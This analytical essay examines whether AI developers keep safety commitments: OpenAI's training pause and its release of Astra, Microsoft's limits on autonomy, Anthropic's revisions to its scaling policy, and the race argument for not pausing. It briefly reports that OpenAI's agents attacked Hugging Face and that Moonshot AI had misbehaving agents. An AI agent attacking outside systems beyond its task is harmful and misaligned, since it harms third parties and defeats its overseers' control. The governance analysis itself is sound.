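On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading company had previously committed to slowing one of its models for that reason.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI says the changes brought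 great cost and delay.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model at the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it greatly strengthened the protections against misuse before the release.

This is good evidence that a leading company will interrupt valuable training because of a danger, but weaker evidence that it will keep to a stop fixed in advance. OpenAI had named the threshold years earlier, but it worked out many of the safeguards during the four weeks before the release and judged for itself that they were sufficient. It also announced that it would rewrite the framework. Axios reports that most of the framework dates from 2023, when the dangers were still theoretical. The revision may well improve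 it, but OpenAI will choose its next threshold after seeing what its current models can do.

An outsider with access to the computers could check whether OpenAI's largest run is still on hold. It would be much harder to check whether OpenAI resumes it for the right reason, because the company wants "more evidence of alignment" but has not said how much. A smaller rule in the same announcement is easier to audit. If OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An evaluator could count the alerts and how often staff paused the activity.

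### What Microsoft will not build

Suleyman (2025), who leads Microsoft's AI division, says in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that the division does not want an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". It wants very advanced systems that serve people and mostly specialise in one field. His main example is medicine, where a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of famously difficult cases, compared with about 20% for doctors.

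The idea resembles Aguirre's Tool AI, but Suleyman does not say how much autonomy is too much, how to tell a specialised system from a general one, or what Microsoft would do if a model turned out to be too autonomous or too general. One of his three promised applications is a companion that helps anyone learn, organise their life and get things done. Those tasks are broad, so the limit must be mainly on autonomy.

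Microsoft could let outsiders check the limit by publishing the longest time a system may act without human approval, the tools it may use and the tests it must fail. Evaluators could then check its systems against these rules. At present, if an outsider objected that a new model was unbounded and Microsoft replied that it was carefully calibrated, neither could prove the other wrong. Suleyman asks who gets to judge whether companies are putting people first, and says nobody has given him a reassuring answer about how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe.

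### Broken, revised or never tested

The clearest broken promises are small. On its page of past policy versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and did not design one set to provide the safety margin it had promised. It thinks these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems reasonable. It also responded by loosening the rules, for instance by extending the time allowed between tests from three months to six.

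Anthropic changed some larger promises before they came due. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025, two months before it first applied the third level. In May, the same month it applied that level, it narrowed the level's security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. It later dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, two weeks after conceding that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research.

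Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, it argued that someone who wanted help with a biological weapon was more likely to trick a public model than to steal one through an employee. But the timing is what we would expect if the argument from temptation is right. A company that was simply learning would probably tighten some of its promises as it approached a threshold. Anthropic did tighten a few, mostly about reporting and outside review, but it mainly loosened its promises about what would make it stop.

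People disagree about whether the February revision broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that the policy always let Anthropic revise it, and included a specific warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely still think it broke its word. The defence is right about the text, but a promise gives little protection if its maker can withdraw it when it becomes a burden. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Those who joined because of the commitment to pause had some reason to feel misled, even if they could have read the warning.

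Many of the remaining promises have not been tested in practice. Nobody knows whether Meta would stop at its critical threshold, or whether Anthropic would delay if all its rivals were careful.

### The race objection

Anthropic's main justification for ending the unilateral pause would apply even if its tests were perfect. An executive told Time, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the argument in more detail:

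1. A developer that stops alone loses its lead.
2. Its rivals carry on, and the least careful of them set the pace.
3. Without a lead, the careful developer can do less safety research and has less influence on companies and governments.
4. Its stop could therefore leave the world less safe.

Premise 1 depends on how long the stop lasts. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. Customers evidently notice quickly when a developer's models fall behind. But the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could afford to pause for a few months. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and still released its most capable model in September. A year would be much more damaging, especially as Anthropic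 has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power whether or not it trains anything new.

Premise 2 depends on the size of the lead. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a leader that stops for a year delays the first dangerous system by only about three months. The delay could be a little longer, because rivals learn from the leader and would have less to learn from if it stopped. Amodei accepts that a company at the front accelerates the whole field.

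Some evidence supports premise 3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. But if Anthropic weakens its commitments, the same influence can lead other companies to weaken theirs. Mowshowitz asks why any other company should promise to pause if Anthropic can't.

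Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion still depends on how the risks compare. Suppose that superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careless company builds it, and a 20% chance if a careful company does. If the careful company stays in the race and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 25%. But if the extra competition rushes both companies and raises each risk by a fifth, the average is 30%, the same as if the careful company had dropped out.

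The argument also sets no upper limit on acceptable risk. A company with a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe could use it to justify continuing if its rival's chance was 50%. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors, to approve any decision that relies heavily on such a comparison. But both are part of the company's own governance, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

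Every developer can argue that if it stopped, less careful rivals would take its place, and each may sincerely believe that it is the careful one. Suleyman describes a "collective action problem", in which less safe systems may advance faster. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose business to rivals if it does not get AI to improve itself. This is an honest account of the pressure, but it adds to that pressure because competitors read the same document. The race objection explains well why companies do not stop, and it reasonably excuses a company that would otherwise be replaced by a worse one.

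The objection has much less force against a limit on every developer, but such a limit is harder to impose because American law can bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not their Chinese competitors. The Indian Express quotes Amodei's view that an agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not be a mortal military threat. If American companies are some months ahead, the government could delay them all by somewhat less than that without losing the lead. A longer delay would need China's agreement. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has also reported misbehaving agents, so China has its own reasons to want control over them, although it might still refuse inspectors.

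### Promises that depend on others

A developer can answer the race objection by promising to stop if its rivals do. Hassabis said in January that he would advocate a pause on those terms. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also supported a pause, but only if several well-funded companies near the frontier, "in multiple countries", agree to stop under the same terms (Fortune, 2026).

Such promises protect a company from falling behind its competitors, but if five companies each promise to stop once the other four have stopped, none of them ever will. They need to stop at the same time, on a signal that all of them can see, and they need to know whose agreement is required. Fortune assumes that Anthropic means OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, which are all American, but Anthropic's reference to several countries suggests that it also wants a Chinese company to join. Amodei also said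 in November that pausing is undesirable as well as infeasible. If he thinks a pause would be a mistake, he has little reason to help bring one about.

### Evaluators and the law

Outside evaluators could tell each company whether the others had stopped. METR's investigation shows that this is practical, since METR examined unreleased models and interviewed the people who built them. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that, before Anthropic announced it had crossed its research threshold, Ajeya Cotra of METR said she thought it already had. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so rivals would have to trust METR's judgment. An evaluator can also establish only that a company has crossed a threshold, and someone else has to make the company stop.

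Legislators have begun to give the frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. It is also unclear what counts as a violation, and if a company has promised only to consider pausing, it would be hard to prove that it broke its promise. Such a law may even encourage vague promises, because companies that make more precise ones are more likely to be fined.

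Anthropic meets such legal requirements through separate documents, so breaking its *Responsible Scaling Policy* would not necessarily break the law. A stronger law would itself set the threshold and the required safeguards, and would let a regulator order a halt. Companies could still argue that the threshold was wrong, but they would have to persuade someone else to change it.
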